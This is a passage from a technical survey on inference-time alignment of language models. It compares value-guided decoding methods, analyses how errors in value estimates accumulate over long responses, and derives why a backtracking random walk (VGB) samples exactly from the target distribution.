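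*Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* handles the noise by training the mean of the predictions along a response to match the final reward, rather than training the prediction for every partial text to match it. This gave better steering than ordinary regression on both models tested. On Qwen3-1.7B, the average reward rose from 13.0 to 16.3 on harmful requests and from 3.1 to 5.5 on general instructions.

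The improvement is hard to attribute to better value estimates, because a flexible enough network can bring this loss to zero with any values for unfinished responses. The prediction for the complete response can offset any error in the earlier ones. In the toy case, the loss for the response 00 is zero whenever V̂(0) and V̂(00) average to 1, which holds for 0 and 2 as well as for 5 and −3. Ordinary regression, by contrast, has the average reward as its unique optimum, however noisy the individual labels are.

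As evidence that its new loss assigns credit properly, Sparse Junction inserts nonsense phrases into responses and measures how far the predictions drop at those tokens compared with the rest of the response. Networks trained with the new loss showed a large drop wherever the phrase was placed, whereas those trained by regression showed one mainly at the beginning. But a true value function would stay low after the nonsense, since the text still contains it, and so would not show much of a drop relative to later tokens. The test therefore measures how well a network scores individual tokens, not how well it estimates value, though such scores may still be useful for steering.

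### Values taken from existing models

Guided decoding needs no further training if an existing model provides something like a value. ARGS (Khanov and colleagues, 2024) uses a reward model built for complete responses to score unfinished ones, and adds a multiple of that score to each candidate token's log-probability.

Rashid and colleagues (2024) objected that such a reward model is mismatched to partial text because its training constrains only the scores of complete responses. Two reward models could agree on every complete response and still give unrelated scores to the first half of a proof, so ARGS does not generally estimate average tilt, average reward or best reward. Rashid and colleagues instead trained on partial responses, giving each the preference label of the finished response. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward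 Augmentation*, reply that the preferred response may not have the better beginning. As with FUDGE, errors in individual labels can average out, but here the labels average to the chance that a completion of one partial response beats a completion of another, rather than to V.

The Sparse Junction experiments support the objection to ARGS. On 100 general instructions, ARGS lowered Qwen3-1.7B's average reward from 1.8 to −9.6, while both trained value networks raised it. The comparison favours the trained networks somewhat, because their labels came from an 8-billion-parameter reward model, while ARGS used a 1.7-billion-parameter one.

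Values can also come from a fine-tuned model. If fine-tuning has reached the KL-regularised optimum, dividing the tuned model's probability of writing s by the untuned model's gives V(s)/Z. The constant Z cancels when the sampler rescales. In the toy case, the ratio for an opening 0 is (1/3)/(1/2) = 2/3, which equals V(0)/Z.

Multiplying the untuned model's probabilities by this ratio gives back the tuned model, so the ratio is useful only for guiding some other model. A typical use is to tune a small model and use the ratio to steer a large one that would be expensive to tune. Integrated Value Guidance (Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses such ratios to steer individual tokens and an explicitly trained value network to choose among blocks. One pass through each small model gives the ratios for the whole vocabulary, and they are consistent from one token to the next, which limits how errors accumulate.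 But the ratios reflect how the small model would continue, and a larger model may finish many responses that the small one cannot.

PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm for fine-tuning language models, trains a second network, called the critic or value network, to predict the score a finished response will receive from the part written so far. Developers usually discard the critic after training. *Don't Throw Away Your Value Model!* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2023) instead uses it in Monte Carlo tree search, which explores several continuations before choosing each token and evaluates them with the critic.

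The critic's target is the average score under the model being tuned, so it changes whenever that model does, as Zhou and colleagues point out. If the score includes the KL penalties, the shortfall formula applied to the completions of s gives a target of Q(s) minus β times the KL divergence between the tuned model's completions and those of π*. The critic therefore gives V only if training has already reached π*.

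| Source of the estimate | What it estimates if training is perfect | Does reweighting then give π*? |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier for a rule (Yang and Klein) | average tilt | yes |
| Regression on rewards, or CD-Q | average reward | no, unless converted for rewards of 0 or 1 |
| Reward distribution (Zhou and colleagues) | average tilt, for any β | yes |
| Reward model for complete responses (ARGS) | undefined for partial responses | no |
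| Ratio of a tuned to an untuned model | average tilt, up to a constant | yes, but only for the untuned model of the pair |
| PPO critic | average score under the tuned model | only if that model is already π* |

### Results on long reasoning and on chat

*Value-Guided Search for Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) is the largest published test of a value network on long reasoning. Reasoning models write thousands of tokens before they answer, so labeling every step takes a lot of work. The researchers had four DeepSeek models of different sizes write solutions to about 45,000 math problems. They cut each solution at four random points and had the smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, complete it once from each cut. After removing problems that the smallest model never solved, they had 2.5 million completions. They trained a value network of the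 same size to predict, at every token of a completion, whether the completion would end in a correct answer, a wrong answer or no answer within the length limit. The predicted probability of a correct answer is the value for a 0/1 tilt.

They used it in beam search. The model extends each partial solution with two candidate blocks of 4,096 tokens, the search keeps the best blocks, and a final vote weights each answer by its value. The test was 120 problems from four high-school competitions, with a budget equivalent to 256 solutions per problem:

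| Method, with the 1.5-billion-parameter model | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| one solution | 19.4% |
| majority vote | 39.7% |
| vote weighted by value, no guidance | 43.2% |
| guided search, then weighted vote | 45.7% |

The results table and main text give a budget of 256 solutions for the 45.7% score. An early abstract gives 64, in a sentence that Wang and colleagues dropped from the abstract of the conference version. OpenAI's o3-mini at medium effort scored 41.0% with a single solution.

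More than half of the six-point gain over majority voting comes from the weighted vote, which uses the value network only on finished solutions. Guidance during generation adds 2.5 points, or three problems out of 120. This effect seems real, because accuracy was lower at every budget when Wang and colleagues chose which blocks to keep at random and left everything else the same.

The guidance is also very sparse. The guided solutions averaged 11,219 tokens, so the search used the value network about three times per solution. Wang and colleagues tried blocks from 16 to 16,384 tokens, and accuracy fell when blocks were shorter than 4,096. This search always keeps the highest estimates, so each additional choice is another chance to select a block whose value the network overestimates. A sampler with exact values would instead benefit from frequent choices.

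The value network helped larger models less. With a 7-billion-parameter model, guided search scored 56.4%, compared with 50.5% for majority voting. With a 14-billion-parameter model, the scores were 61.0% and 59.6%. On one of the four competitions, the largest model scored 59.6% with guidance and 67.0% without it. This fits the definition of value, which depends on the model being sampled, because the network had learned how often the smallest model would finish correctly.

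Sparse Junction Steering reaches a similar conclusion about how often to steer in chat, where responses are much shorter. It reweights a token only when the model's next-token distribution has high entropy, meaning that the probability is spread over many tokens. In most settings, steering between 20% and 80% of tokens gave the highest reward. Compared with steering every token, selective steering raised the average reward on general instructions from 4.2 to 6.2 for Qwen3-1.7B and from 9.7 to 11.1 for Qwen3-4B. It lowered the average reward by 0.2 to 0.5 on harmful requests and, for a Llama model, on general instructions too.

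If the value estimates were exact, leaving some tokens unsteered could not improve the KL-regularised score. The Qwen models' gains from doing so therefore suggest that steering by their value estimates made the results worse where the model already gave one next token a high probability. Part of the error is built into the method, which reweights by average reward and takes its labels from responses written by many other models.

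Steering about 20% of tokens matched the reward of choosing the best of eight complete responses. However, steering chose among the 10 most probable tokens, while best-of-eight sampled from the top 40, so its candidates included more low-probability text.

Best-of-N clearly achieved the best balance of helpfulness and harmlessness in a 2026 comparison by Chittepu and colleagues, which tested it against ARGS, Rashid and colleagues' method and CD-Q on 1,024 prompts. They trained separate models of helpfulness and harm, combined them into one reward, and used it in all four methods to guide Llama and Qwen models of 3 billion parameters. For the Llama model, all three token-level methods were less helpful than the unguided model according to an independent reward model, although they were less harmful. GPT-4o-mini, used as a judge, gave broadly the same ranking and rated CD-Q the best of the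 token-level methods.

The comparison shows that a good reward model for complete responses can easily be a poor guide for partial ones. It does not test next-token reweighting with a well-trained V̂, because none of the three token-level methods estimates the average tilt. Chittepu and colleagues also wrote their own version of CD-Q because no code was available.

### Cost per token

The compute needed for guidance depends on the size of the value network and how many texts it scores. With a value network the size of the language model and 10 candidates per step, Sparse Junction Steering estimates that steering every token takes about 10 times the compute of ordinary decoding, and steering 20% of tokens takes about twice. In the same paper, steering combined with best-of-N matched the quality of best-of-N alone with far fewer responses. This cut sampling time on one GPU from 58.5 to 10.7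 seconds for Qwen3-1.7B, though memory use roughly doubled.

A network can also output values for every token in the vocabulary in one pass. Zhou and colleagues tried this for Q♯, and accuracy was about one point lower than when they scored each extended text separately. They suggest that separate scoring helps because it uses more computation on each token.

Scoring only at the ends of blocks takes much less computation. Wang and colleagues estimate that their guidance uses well under 1% of the operations needed for generation. That figure is hard to reconcile with a separate value network of the same size as the generator, which has to process every token in a block before it can score the end. Processing a block should take about as many operations as generating it, though it is much faster because the network can process all the tokens in parallel.

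Guidance can also slow generation too much to justify the gain in reward. *FastGuide* (2026) studies diffusion language models, which fill in the tokens of a response in any order. In these models, guidance raised the reward by 0.6 to 1.0 points over best-of-N but took 3.5 to 4.4 times as long. *FastGuide* reuses earlier computations to run 2.8 to 4.4 times faster than full guidance. Its reward stays within 0.75 points of full guidance's, but a loss of 0.75 points would cancel most or all of the gain over best-of-N.

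## How small value errors accumulate over a long response

When the values are only estimates, next-token reweighting still samples from a definite distribution, and we can write it down. Let W(s) be the average estimate one token later:

W(s) = Σ_a π_ref(a | s) V̂(sa).

The sampler adds the token a to s with probability π_ref(a | s) V̂(sa) / W(s). If we multiply these probabilities along a complete response y and pair each estimate with the average that follows it, we get

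π̂(y) = π_ref(y) × V̂(y)/W(root) × ∏ V̂(s)/W(s),

where the product runs over the H − 1 partial responses between the root and y. With exact values, V̂(s) = W(s) at each of them, so the product is 1 and π̂ is the target π*. With estimates, each ratio can be slightly off, and a long response multiplies many of them together.

In the toy case, suppose the estimates for the two opening tokens are swapped, so V̂(0) = 1 and V̂(1) = 1/2, while the scores of complete responses are exact. The ratio V̂(s)/W(s) is then 2 at node 0 and 1/2 at node 1. The sampler writes 00 with probability 2/3, and 10 and 11 with probability 1/6 each, while the target gives each of these three responses probability 1/3. The sampler still never writes the forbidden 01, so the error affects only the proportions of the allowed responses.

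### Errors of ten per cent

Those estimates were off by a factor of two, but Rohatgi and colleagues show that much smaller errors do as much damage when responses are long. In their example, the reference model writes H letters, each drawn uniformly from a, b and c, and the rule forbids c. A partial response of h letters with no c has value (2/3)^(H−h), and the target distribution draws each letter independently and uniformly from a and b. The value estimate is too high by a factor of 1 + ε when the last letter is an a, and exact otherwise.

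The sampler then writes a with probability (1 + ε)/(2 + ε) at every step, which is 0.524 for ε = 0.1. For a single letter this hardly matters, but the effect grows with length:

| Response length H | Average number of a's, target | Average number of a's, sampler | Total variation distance | How much too rare a response with equal numbers of a and b is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 52.4 | 0.19 | 1.12 times |
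| 1,000 | 500 | 524 | 0.55 | 3.1 times |
| 10,000 | 5,000 | 5,238 | 0.98 | 85,000 times |

Under either distribution, all responses with the same number of a's are equally likely, so the distance between the distributions depends only on how their counts of a's differ. The gap between the average counts grows in proportion to H, while the random spread of the counts grows only as √H. The ratio of the gap to the spread is therefore of order ε√H, and Rohatgi and colleagues prove that the total variation distance is at least of order min(ε√H, 1).

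The last column matters for repairing the output afterwards, for instance by drawing many responses and reweighting them. At least half of the target's responses have no more a's than b's. At H = 10,000, the sampler gives each of these at most 1/85,000 of its probability under the target, so it would rarely produce one to reweight. Scoring complete responses exactly doesn't help much, since it removes the bias from only the last letter.

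Errors that don't favour one letter also accumulate. If every partial response had its own independent random error, the logarithm of π̂(y)/π*(y) would be a sum of about H small random terms, so its spread would again grow as √H.

### Guidance one token late

In a second example from Rohatgi and colleagues, the value estimate lags by one token, so V̂(sa) = V(s). The reference model generates H uniform random bits, the reward is the fraction of ones, and β = 1/H. The tilt is then e raised to the number of ones, and under the target distribution, each bit is independently 1 with probability e/(1 + e) ≈ 0.73.

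V̂(s0) and V̂(s1) are equal, so they cancel when the sampler normalises, and it writes uniform random bits as the reference model does. Its average reward is 0.50, whereas exact values would give 0.73. On the KL-regularised objective it scores 0.50, against a maximum of log((1 + e)/2) ≈ 0.62. Yet no estimate is wrong by more than a factor of (1 + e)/2 ≈ 1.86, however long the response is.

This kind of delay is plausible in practice, because a finished step of a solution is often easier to judge than an unfinished one. The late estimate shows whether the previous bit was a good choice, but a sampler that only moves forward can't act on that. The backtracking walk addresses this by letting the sampler delete the bit.

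### How fast the error can grow

Rohatgi and colleagues also bound the damage from above. If the error factor is κ, meaning that V̂ and V never differ by more than a factor of κ in either direction, the sampler's output is within total variation distance

H √(2 log κ)

of the target, when the vocabulary is small enough to enumerate. Rejection sampling adds a small error that more attempts can reduce.

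The proof looks at one token first. After a partial response s, the ratio between the sampler's and the target's probability for the token a is

[V̂(sa)/V(sa)] × [V(s)/W(s)].

Each bracket is at most κ, so the ratio is at most κ². The KL divergence between the two next-token distributions is an average of logarithms of such ratios, so it is at most 2 log κ. By Pinsker's inequality, total variation distance is at most the square root of half the KL divergence. The distance for one token is therefore at most √(log κ), which is within the looser bound of √(2 log κ).

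The bound for one token extends to H tokens through a series of samplers. The first uses the exact values throughout, the second uses the estimates for the first token only, the third uses them for the first two, and so on. Each sampler differs from the next in how it chooses a single token, and since both choose later tokens the same way, those tokens can't increase the distance between the two samplers. Adding up the H distances gives the bound for the full response.

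For κ = 1.1 and H = 100 the bound is 44, which is no use for a distance that never exceeds 1. The true distance in the three-letter example was 0.19. Most of the slack comes from replacing an average of logarithms by their maximum. The logarithm of V̂/V lies in an interval of width 2 log κ, and Hoeffding's lemma, a standard inequality for bounded random variables, then limits the KL divergence at each token to (log κ)²/2. These divergences add up along the response, so

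KL(π̂‖π*) ≤ H (log κ)²/2,

and by Pinsker's inequality the total variation distance is at most ½ √H log κ. For κ = 1.1 and H = 100, this is 0.48. The three-letter example is therefore about as bad as small errors can get, up to a constant factor. By the shortfall formula, the KL-regularised score is at most βH(log κ)²/2 below the best possible.

This bound guarantees a distance of at most 0.1 only if the estimates are within about 2% of the true values at H = 100 and within 0.2% at H = 10,000. It is hard to train a network to that accuracy on noisy labels. But H is the number of steps at which the sampler uses the estimate, so a sampler that chooses among blocks of 100 tokens has a hundredth as many errors to accumulate, although coverage is worse for long blocks.

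### Estimates that agree with their successors

Some wrong estimates don't accumulate at all. Suppose V̂(s) = W(s) for every partial response, so that each estimate equals the average of the estimates one token later. Rohatgi and colleagues call such an estimate consistent. The ratios in the product formula are then all 1, and the sampler's output is

π̂(y) = π_ref(y) V̂(y) / V̂(root).

This samples exactly from a distribution tilted by V̂(y), which is slightly wrong, instead of τ(y). Rohatgi and colleagues show that its distance from the target is at most √(2 log κ), with no factor of H. Applying the sharper argument to the whole response as one step gives a bound of ½ log κ, which is about 0.05 for κ = 1.1.

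The estimates in both examples fail this test. In the three-letter example, W(s) is 1 + ε/2 times the true value for every s without a c, while V̂(s) is 1 + ε times the true value after an a and exact after a b. An estimate that scores complete responses exactly is consistent only if it is exact everywhere, because consistency lets us work backwards from the complete responses and recover V. So a developer who uses the true reward for complete responses and an imperfect value network for partial ones gets an inconsistent estimate.

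Regression gives no reason to expect consistency, but the ratio of a tuned model to the reference model has it automatically. Define

V̂(sa) = V̂(s) × π̃(a | s)/π_ref(a | s)

for a tuned model π̃. The average over next tokens is V̂(s), because the probabilities π̃(a | s) sum to one. Rohatgi and colleagues offer this as an explanation of why Integrated Value Guidance worked better with model ratios than with an explicitly trained value network when steering single tokens.

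The explanation is only partial, for two reasons. First, consistency moves the difficulty into κ. If the tuned model is the biased sampler from the three-letter example, its ratio to the reference model is a consistent estimate and each letter's probability is off by only about 5%, but the errors multiply to a factor of 105 for the response of 100 a's. The guarantee is useful only if the tuned model's probabilities are nearly right for whole responses. Second, the ratio is consistent only for the untuned model of the pair. When Integrated Value Guidance steers a larger model, the average under that model's next-token probabilities need not equal V̂(s).

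### Grammar masks as crude values

The most widely used form of next-token reweighting uses a very rough value estimate. When a program needs valid JSON or SQL from a language model, it runs a parser alongside the model. At each step the parser blocks every token that would make valid output impossible, and the sampler rescales the probabilities of the rest. Dang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals*, describe this as the method used by open-source tools such as Outlines and XGrammar, and note that commercial model providers also deploy it widely.

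Such a mask is the yes-or-no check that already gave the wrong distribution in the toy case. Park, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*, call the true value of a partial response its "expected future grammaticality" and point out that masking replaces every positive value by 1. (*Attention Meets Reachability*, a 2026 paper on grammar-constrained decoding, identifies reweighting by the true value as a Doob h-transform, the standard way to condition a Markov chain on a future event.)

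Park and colleagues demonstrated this effect in Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct. They asked the model for a binary string that ends in 1, which it writes correctly about 90% of the time. When they applied a grammar that permits only 00000 and five-bit strings starting with 1, only 30% of the masked sampler's strings ended in 1. The grammar has the same structure as the earlier 20-bit rule. The masked sampler starts with 0 about half the time and can then write only 00000, which does not end in 1.

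Park and colleagues explain this result with a simplified model that generates each 0 with probability 0.45 and stops after 00000 with probability 10⁻⁸. The true value of an opening 0 is then about 4 × 10⁻¹⁰, so the mask overestimates it by a factor of more than two billion.

A mask can distort ordinary prose too. Rohatgi and colleagues had a small Qwen model write a sentence without the letter "e", and in one masked output a customer wants to buy "two hamburgars". The opening "hamburg" breaks no rule, but the model would nearly always continue it with an "e". An accurate value estimate would have been low at "hamburg" and steered the sampler to another word.

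Masking does little harm when the reference model already follows the format. Rescaling can only raise the probability of a valid response, so the masked sampler produces each valid y with probability at least π_ref(y), which equals Z π*(y). If the sampler always finishes, its total variation distance from the target is therefore at most 1 − Z. For a reference model that writes valid JSON 99% of the time, that distance is at most 0.01. In the toy case, the bound is 1/4 and the actual distance is 1/6.

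The proviso about finishing matters because, as Dang and colleagues point out, a sampler can keep opening braces until it reaches the length limit, which leaves the final text invalid even though every token was valid. For rules that a finite automaton can check, they compute which tokens still permit a valid ending within the remaining length and block the others. This guarantees a valid output but doesn't account for how likely each completion is.

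Speculative decoding, which speeds up sampling, doesn't remove the bias either. A small model drafts several tokens, and a large model accepts or rejects them in a way that preserves the large model's distribution. According to *Future Validity is the Missing Statistic* (2026), combining speculative decoding with a mask preserves the masked distribution, including its bias.

### Better estimates for grammars

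Park and colleagues propose ASAp, a method that improves the mask as the sampler runs. It starts with an estimate of 1 for every permitted partial response. After each sample, it works backward from the end of the sampled response, replacing each estimate with the average of the current estimates one token later. In the toy case, half the probability after 0 leads to the forbidden 01, so V̂(0) drops from 1 to 1/2 the first time the sampler writes 00. All later samples are exact.

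ASAp therefore makes the estimates consistent in the part of the tree it has already sampled, and bias enters only where a response leaves that part. The estimates never fall below the true values, and Park and colleagues prove that they converge to them, but exploring enough of the tree can take many samples. *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024) explains that the method works well when a few errors account for most of the invalid probability, but the number of possible errors can grow exponentially with length, and ASAp has to discover each one. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) cites experiments in which ASAp took thousands of samples to start converging, and proposes a Markov chain instead.

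*Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling* (2025) describes a method that also records invalid prefixes, but uses them to avoid repeating failures in rejection sampling. Every accepted sample, including the first, follows the target distribution exactly, but the method has to discard failed attempts.

A third approach is to learn the values in advance. Özgü, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Parser Already Knows*, draw 1,000 unconstrained texts for each grammar and label the partial texts the way FUDGE does. But their predictor is only a logistic regression or a small network, and its inputs are the parser's current state and the candidate token. The parser already computes that state for the mask, so the predictor adds little computation.

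Özgü and colleagues tested this with a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on 14 grammars for short formulas about bit vectors. The KL divergence from the target averaged 0.16 for masking and 0.04 for the logistic regression, which was also slightly faster, at 2.5 seconds per output versus 3.0. ASAp averaged 0.35 and took 16.6 seconds, though they stopped it after 100 samples per grammar, long before it could be expected to converge. On four database queries, the logistic regression beat masking on three and did worse on the one that had to join two tables. Some error remains at each step because two texts can leave the parser in the same state and still have very different chances of ending in a valid output.

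These divergences probably understate the error masking can cause. Özgü and colleagues computed them only over valid outputs that appeared among 1,000 unconstrained samples from the model, rescaling both distributions to sum to one over that set. In the simplified version of Park and colleagues' example, the model would almost never write 00000 without the mask, so that output would be missing from the set, even though the masked sampler writes it about half the time.

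## A random walk that can delete tokens, and its stationary distribution

If a sampler can delete tokens as well as add them, its long-run distribution over complete responses can be exactly π*, even when the value estimates for partial responses are wrong. The idea comes from 1980s research on drawing a random solution to a combinatorial problem, given estimates of how many solutions there are.

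### Counting and sampling

In 1986, Mark Jerrum, Leslie Valiant and Vijay Vazirani showed that for a large class of problems, anyone who can count solutions efficiently can also sample them efficiently, and vice versa. Oveis Gharan (2024), in *Equivalence of Counting and Sampling*, explains the argument using matchings. A matching is a set of edges in a graph, no two of which share an endpoint. To draw one uniformly at random, the sampler picks an edge and counts the matchings that contain it and those that don't. It includes the edge with probability equal to the fraction of matchings that contain it, then repeats on what is left of the graph.

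For example, a path of three edges has five matchings: the empty one, three with a single edge, and one with both outer edges. Two of the five contain the first edge, so the sampler includes it with probability 2/5. If it does, the middle edge is no longer available, and the sampler includes the last edge with probability 1/2. Each of the two matchings that contain the first edge therefore has probability 1/5, as uniform sampling requires.

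The argument applies to self-reducible problems, in which each decision leaves a smaller problem of the same kind. Writing a response token by token also has this property, and the 1986 sampler is next-token reweighting with counts in place of values. Both methods can accumulate errors when the counts or values are only approximate. A graph with n vertices can require around n² decisions, each of which may add to the error. Oveis Gharan therefore uses counts with a relative error below 1/n³, which is one in a million for n = 100.

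With counts this accurate, a rejection step can remove the remaining error. The sampler computes the probability π̃(M) that its decisions produce the matching M, and accepts M with probability α/π̃(M), where α is a lower bound on π̃(M) over all matchings. It then outputs every matching with the same probability, α, provided the counter always gives the same answer for the same graph.

When the errors are larger, this repair needs too many samples. In the three-letter example with estimates up to 10% too high, next-token reweighting makes the response of all b's too rare by a factor of about 1.05^H. The rejection step would have to make every other response too rare by the same factor, so it would accept about one response in 130 at H = 100, and one in 10²¹ at H = 1,000.

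In *Approximate counting, uniform generation and rapidly mixing Markov chains*, Sinclair and Jerrum (1989) solved the problem by letting the sampler go back up the tree. *Liftings of tree-structured Markov chains (extended abstract)* (Hayes and Sinclair, 2010) describes the result as a chain that uses approximate counts of the leaves in each subtree to sample a leaf uniformly from a large tree. Errors in those counts do not accumulate, so the counts can be very rough.

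According to Oveis Gharan, a fast method that counts the solutions of a self-reducible problem to within a factor of 1,000, or even n^1000, can therefore be used to count them to any desired accuracy. The rough counts guide the walk, which produces nearly uniform samples. When the solutions are matchings in a graph, the fraction of samples that leave out a given edge estimates the ratio of the number of matchings without that edge to the total. Multiplying such ratios while removing the edges one at a time gives an accurate count for the whole graph.

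### Values are weighted counts

When the reference model is uniform and the tilt is 0 or 1, the value of a partial response is the fraction of its completions that are permitted.

The earlier derivation of π*(s) showed that, for a general model and tilt, π_ref(s)V(s) is the sum of π_ref(y)τ(y) over the complete responses y that begin with s. This sum counts the leaves below s, with each leaf y weighted by π_ref(y)τ(y) instead of 1. Rohatgi and colleagues use this correspondence to extend the Sinclair–Jerrum walk to language models, and call their version VGB, for value-guided sampling with stochastic backtracking.

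### How VGB moves

VGB starts at the empty response and takes a fixed number of steps T. When it is at a partial response s, a step works as follows:

1. With probability 1/2, stay at s and end the step.
2. Otherwise, give each one-token extension sa the weight π_ref(a | s) V̂(sa).
3. Give the parent of s, which is s without its last token, the weight V̂(s).
4. Move to one of these neighbours with probability proportional to its weight.

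The empty response has no parent, so the walk can only add a token there. From a complete response, it can only delete one. For complete responses, V̂(y) is the exact tilt τ(y). After T steps, VGB returns the current response if it is complete and otherwise starts again.

Without the parent's weight and the pauses, this would be next-token reweighting. The total weight of the extensions of s is W(s), the average estimate one token later. So whenever the walk leaves a partial response s that is not empty, it deletes a token with probability

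V̂(s) / (V̂(s) + W(s)).

In VGB, the odds of deleting a token rather than adding one are V̂(s)/W(s), the same ratio that distorts a response's probability in next-token reweighting. With exact values, V̂(s) = W(s), so the walk deletes half the time. If V̂(s) is too high compared with the estimates that follow it, the walk deletes more often.

If we write the estimates on the scale of the reward, with Q̂ = β log V̂, the logarithm of these odds is

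( Q̂(s) − β log Σ_a π_ref(a | s) exp(Q̂(sa)/β) ) / β.

The expression in the outer brackets is the amount by which Q̂ violates the soft Bellman equation at s. The walk therefore tends to delete tokens where this amount is positive and add them where it is negative.

The earlier example of guidance one token late, where the target favours ones but the estimate ignores the last bit, shows how deletion can help. Like next-token reweighting, the walk adds uniformly random bits, except at the final position, where it uses the exact tilt. But V̂(s)/W(s) is about 0.68 if s ends in 1 and about 1.86 if s ends in 0, so the walk deletes the last bit in 41% of its moves from a response ending in 1 and 65% of its moves from one ending in 0.

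The pauses also keep the walk from alternating between even and odd lengths. Every move changes the length of the response by one, so a walk that never paused would always have an even length after an even number of moves, and its distribution would never settle. The walk has the same stationary distribution without pauses, but it needs them to converge to that distribution. Rohatgi and colleagues write instead that the pauses are needed for a stationary distribution to exist.

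If there are too many tokens or blocks to enumerate, VGB can choose its move by rejection sampling. From a partial response between the root and the leaves, it proposes deletion with probability 1/2, and otherwise draws an extension from π_ref. It accepts a deletion with probability proportional to V̂(s) and an extension with probability proportional to V̂(sa). The desired probability of a deletion is at most 2 times its proposal probability, and the desired probability of an extension is at most κ² C_step times its proposal probability. Setting the sampler's threshold therefore requires rough estimates of the error factor κ and the single-step coverage coefficient C_step.

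Each move depends on the previous one, so a single walk can't be split among several processors. *Reject, Resample, Repeat* (Golowich, Chen and colleagues, 2026) calls the method inherently sequential for this reason.

### Deriving the stationary distribution

We can find the stationary distribution by giving a weight to every edge of the generation tree. Let the edge between a node v and its parent have the weight

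f(v) = π_ref(v) V̂(v),

where π_ref(v) is the probability that the reference model's response begins with v.

At a node s, each of these edge weights is π_ref(s) times the weight that VGB uses. The edge above s has weight π_ref(s)V̂(s), and VGB gives the parent weight V̂(s). The edge down to sa has weight π_ref(sa)V̂(sa) = π_ref(s) × π_ref(a | s)V̂(sa), and VGB gives that extension weight π_ref(a | s)V̂(sa). The common factor π_ref(s) doesn't affect the probabilities, so when the walk moves, it chooses among the edges at s in proportion to f.

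Write m(s) for the sum of the weights of all edges at s. Since the walk moves half the time, the probability of going from s to a neighbour t is

P(s→t) = f(edge between s and t) / (2 m(s)).

Let μ(s) = m(s)/F, where F is the sum of m over all nodes. Then

μ(s) P(s→t) = f(edge between s and t) / (2F).

The right-hand side stays the same if we swap s and t, because both nodes share the same edge. So μ satisfies detailed balance, which makes it the stationary distribution. Each node's probability is proportional to the sum of its edge weights, which we call its mass.

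A complete response y is a leaf, so it has only one edge, and its mass is the weight of that edge:

m(y) = π_ref(y) V̂(y) = π_ref(y) τ(y).

The target distribution π* gives a complete response y the probability π_ref(y)τ(y)/Z. The walk's stationary distribution over complete responses is therefore exactly π*. The estimates for partial responses don't appear in the formula for π*, so their errors cannot affect it.

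The deletion probabilities have to depend on the estimates for this to work. If a sampler instead deleted a token with probability 1/2 at every partial response, and chose new tokens by next-token reweighting, the edge above s would have the same weight as all the edges below s combined. Working down from the root, we would find that the weight of each leaf's edge is proportional to the product of the next-token reweighting probabilities along the response. The distribution over complete responses would therefore be π̂, the same wrong distribution that next-token reweighting produces without deletions.

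When V̂(s) is too high, VGB puts extra weight on the edge between s and its parent. The walk then moves from the parent to s too often, but it also moves back from s too often, and in the long run the two flows are equal. The overestimate therefore changes how often the walk crosses that edge without changing the share of complete responses that lie below it.

### The toy case with swapped estimates

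The earlier toy example with faulty estimates had V̂(0) = 1 and V̂(1) = 1/2, the reverse of the true values, and exact scores for complete responses. The edge above 0 then has weight 1/2 × 1 = 1/2, while the edge above 1 has weight 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. Every permitted complete response has an edge of weight 1/4. Adding up the edges at each node gives the masses:

| Node | Edge above, exact values | Mass, exact values | Edge above, swapped estimates | Mass, swapped estimates |
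|---|---|---|---|---|
| empty response | none | 3/4 | none | 3/4 |
| 0 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/4 | 3/4 |
| 00 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| 01 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| 11 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

The masses add up to 3 in both cases, so each permitted response has stationary probability 1/12. Given that a response is complete, each permitted one has probability 1/3, which matches the target distribution. Next-token reweighting with the same swapped estimates generates 00 with probability 2/3.

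The individual moves show how the errors cancel. When the walk leaves the empty response, it moves to 0 with probability 2/3, as next-token reweighting would. But when it leaves 0, it deletes the 0 with probability 2/3 and moves to 00 with probability 1/3. When it leaves 1, it deletes the 1, moves to 10, or moves to 11, each with probability 1/3.

The errors do affect the walk's distribution over partial responses. The mass of a partial response s that is not empty is

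m(s) = π_ref(s) × (V̂(s) + W(s)).

With exact values this is 2 π_ref(s)V(s), which is proportional to the probability that a response from the target begins with s. In the toy case, the masses of 0 and 1 are then in the correct ratio of 1 to 2, but with the swapped estimates they are equal. Taking a partial response from the walk and finishing it by next-token reweighting would therefore generally give a biased result, even if the walk has converged.

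Complete responses from the walk can also be used to correct the estimates, much as samples can be used to improve counts. With the swapped estimates, a third of the complete responses still start with 0 and the rest with 1. The reference model starts with 0 and 1 equally often, so V(0) must be half of V(1), not twice V(1) as estimated.

### How often the walk is at a complete response

The toy walk has the right distribution over complete responses, but it is at a complete response only a quarter of the time. This share gets smaller as responses get longer.

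To find it in general, let E_h be the average of V̂ over partial responses of h tokens drawn from π_ref. The edges between lengths h − 1 and h have a total weight of E_h. Each edge counts towards the masses of two nodes, so the total mass of the tree is twice the sum of all the edge weights. The leaves have a combined mass of E_H, which equals Z because the scores of complete responses are exact. Their share is therefore

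Z / ( 2 (E_1 + E_2 + … + E_H) ).

With exact values, the average at every length is Z, so the leaves hold 1/(2H) of the mass. The empty response also holds 1/(2H), and each length in between holds 1/H. For responses of 100 tokens, a converged walk is at a complete response with probability 1/200, so VGB would need about 200 runs on average to return one.

If the estimates are off by at most a factor of κ, each E_h is between Z/κ and κZ. The leaves then hold between 1/(2κH) and κ/(2H) of the mass, where the lower bound was proved by Rohatgi and colleagues. A 10% error in the estimates therefore changes the number of runs by at most about 10%.

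Errors at the same length can also cancel in the average, which is why the leaves' share of the mass in the toy walk is 1/4 with either set of estimates. In the late-guidance example, the share is exactly 1/(2H). In the three-letter example with ε = 0.1 and 10,000 letters, it is 1/21,000, compared with 1/20,000 for exact values.

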